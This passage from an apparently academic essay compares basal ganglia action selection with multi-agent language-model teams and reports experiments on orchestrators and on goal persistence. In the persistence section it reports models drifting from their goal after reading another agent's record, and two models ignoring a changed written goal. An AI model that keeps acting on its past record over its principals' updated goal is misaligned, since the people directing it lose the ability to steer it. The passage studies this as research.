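An orchestrator's ability to understand proposals may matter less than the quality of the agents. In Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, strong agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak agents under a strong one in all three model families. With Anthropic's models, strong agents under a weak orchestrator even beat a team of all strong models, by 42% to 32%. This result comes from one set of tasks, but it fits Redgrave and colleagues' idea that a simple switch can be enough when the controllers are capable.

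The wiring argument for a central switch applies only partly to teams of language-model agents. Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams took 27.7 turns per task and their leaderless teams took 26.1, so central control saved no turns in these small teams. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, however, self-organizing teams sent more messages than teams with assigned work, and the number grew with team size.

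### Where an agent's persistence comes from

In the extended basal ganglia model, an action persists because its selection feeds back into its salience. A language-model agent could persist with an action because of the record in its context, a written goal or plan, or tendencies it acquired in training.

Menon and colleagues' experiments partly separate these sources. When the researchers gave models another agent's record and left the goal unchanged, several models drifted from it. The record therefore acts like positive feedback, with past actions making similar ones more likely whether or not they serve the goal. When the researchers changed the written goal, two models carried on as before, so the written goal isn't always enough to override the record. Different models reacted differently to the same record and goal, so training matters too. Stating the goal more explicitly helped GPT-5-mini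 a great deal and most other models only slightly.

None of these experiments tested plan files, which some agents write at the start of a task and reread as they work. A plan file could work like a latch, because it survives when the record outgrows the context window. It could also cause lock-in by preserving a plan that no longer makes sense. To test this, researchers could stop an agent halfway through a long task, delete its record, its plan file or both, and see whether it resumes the same work.
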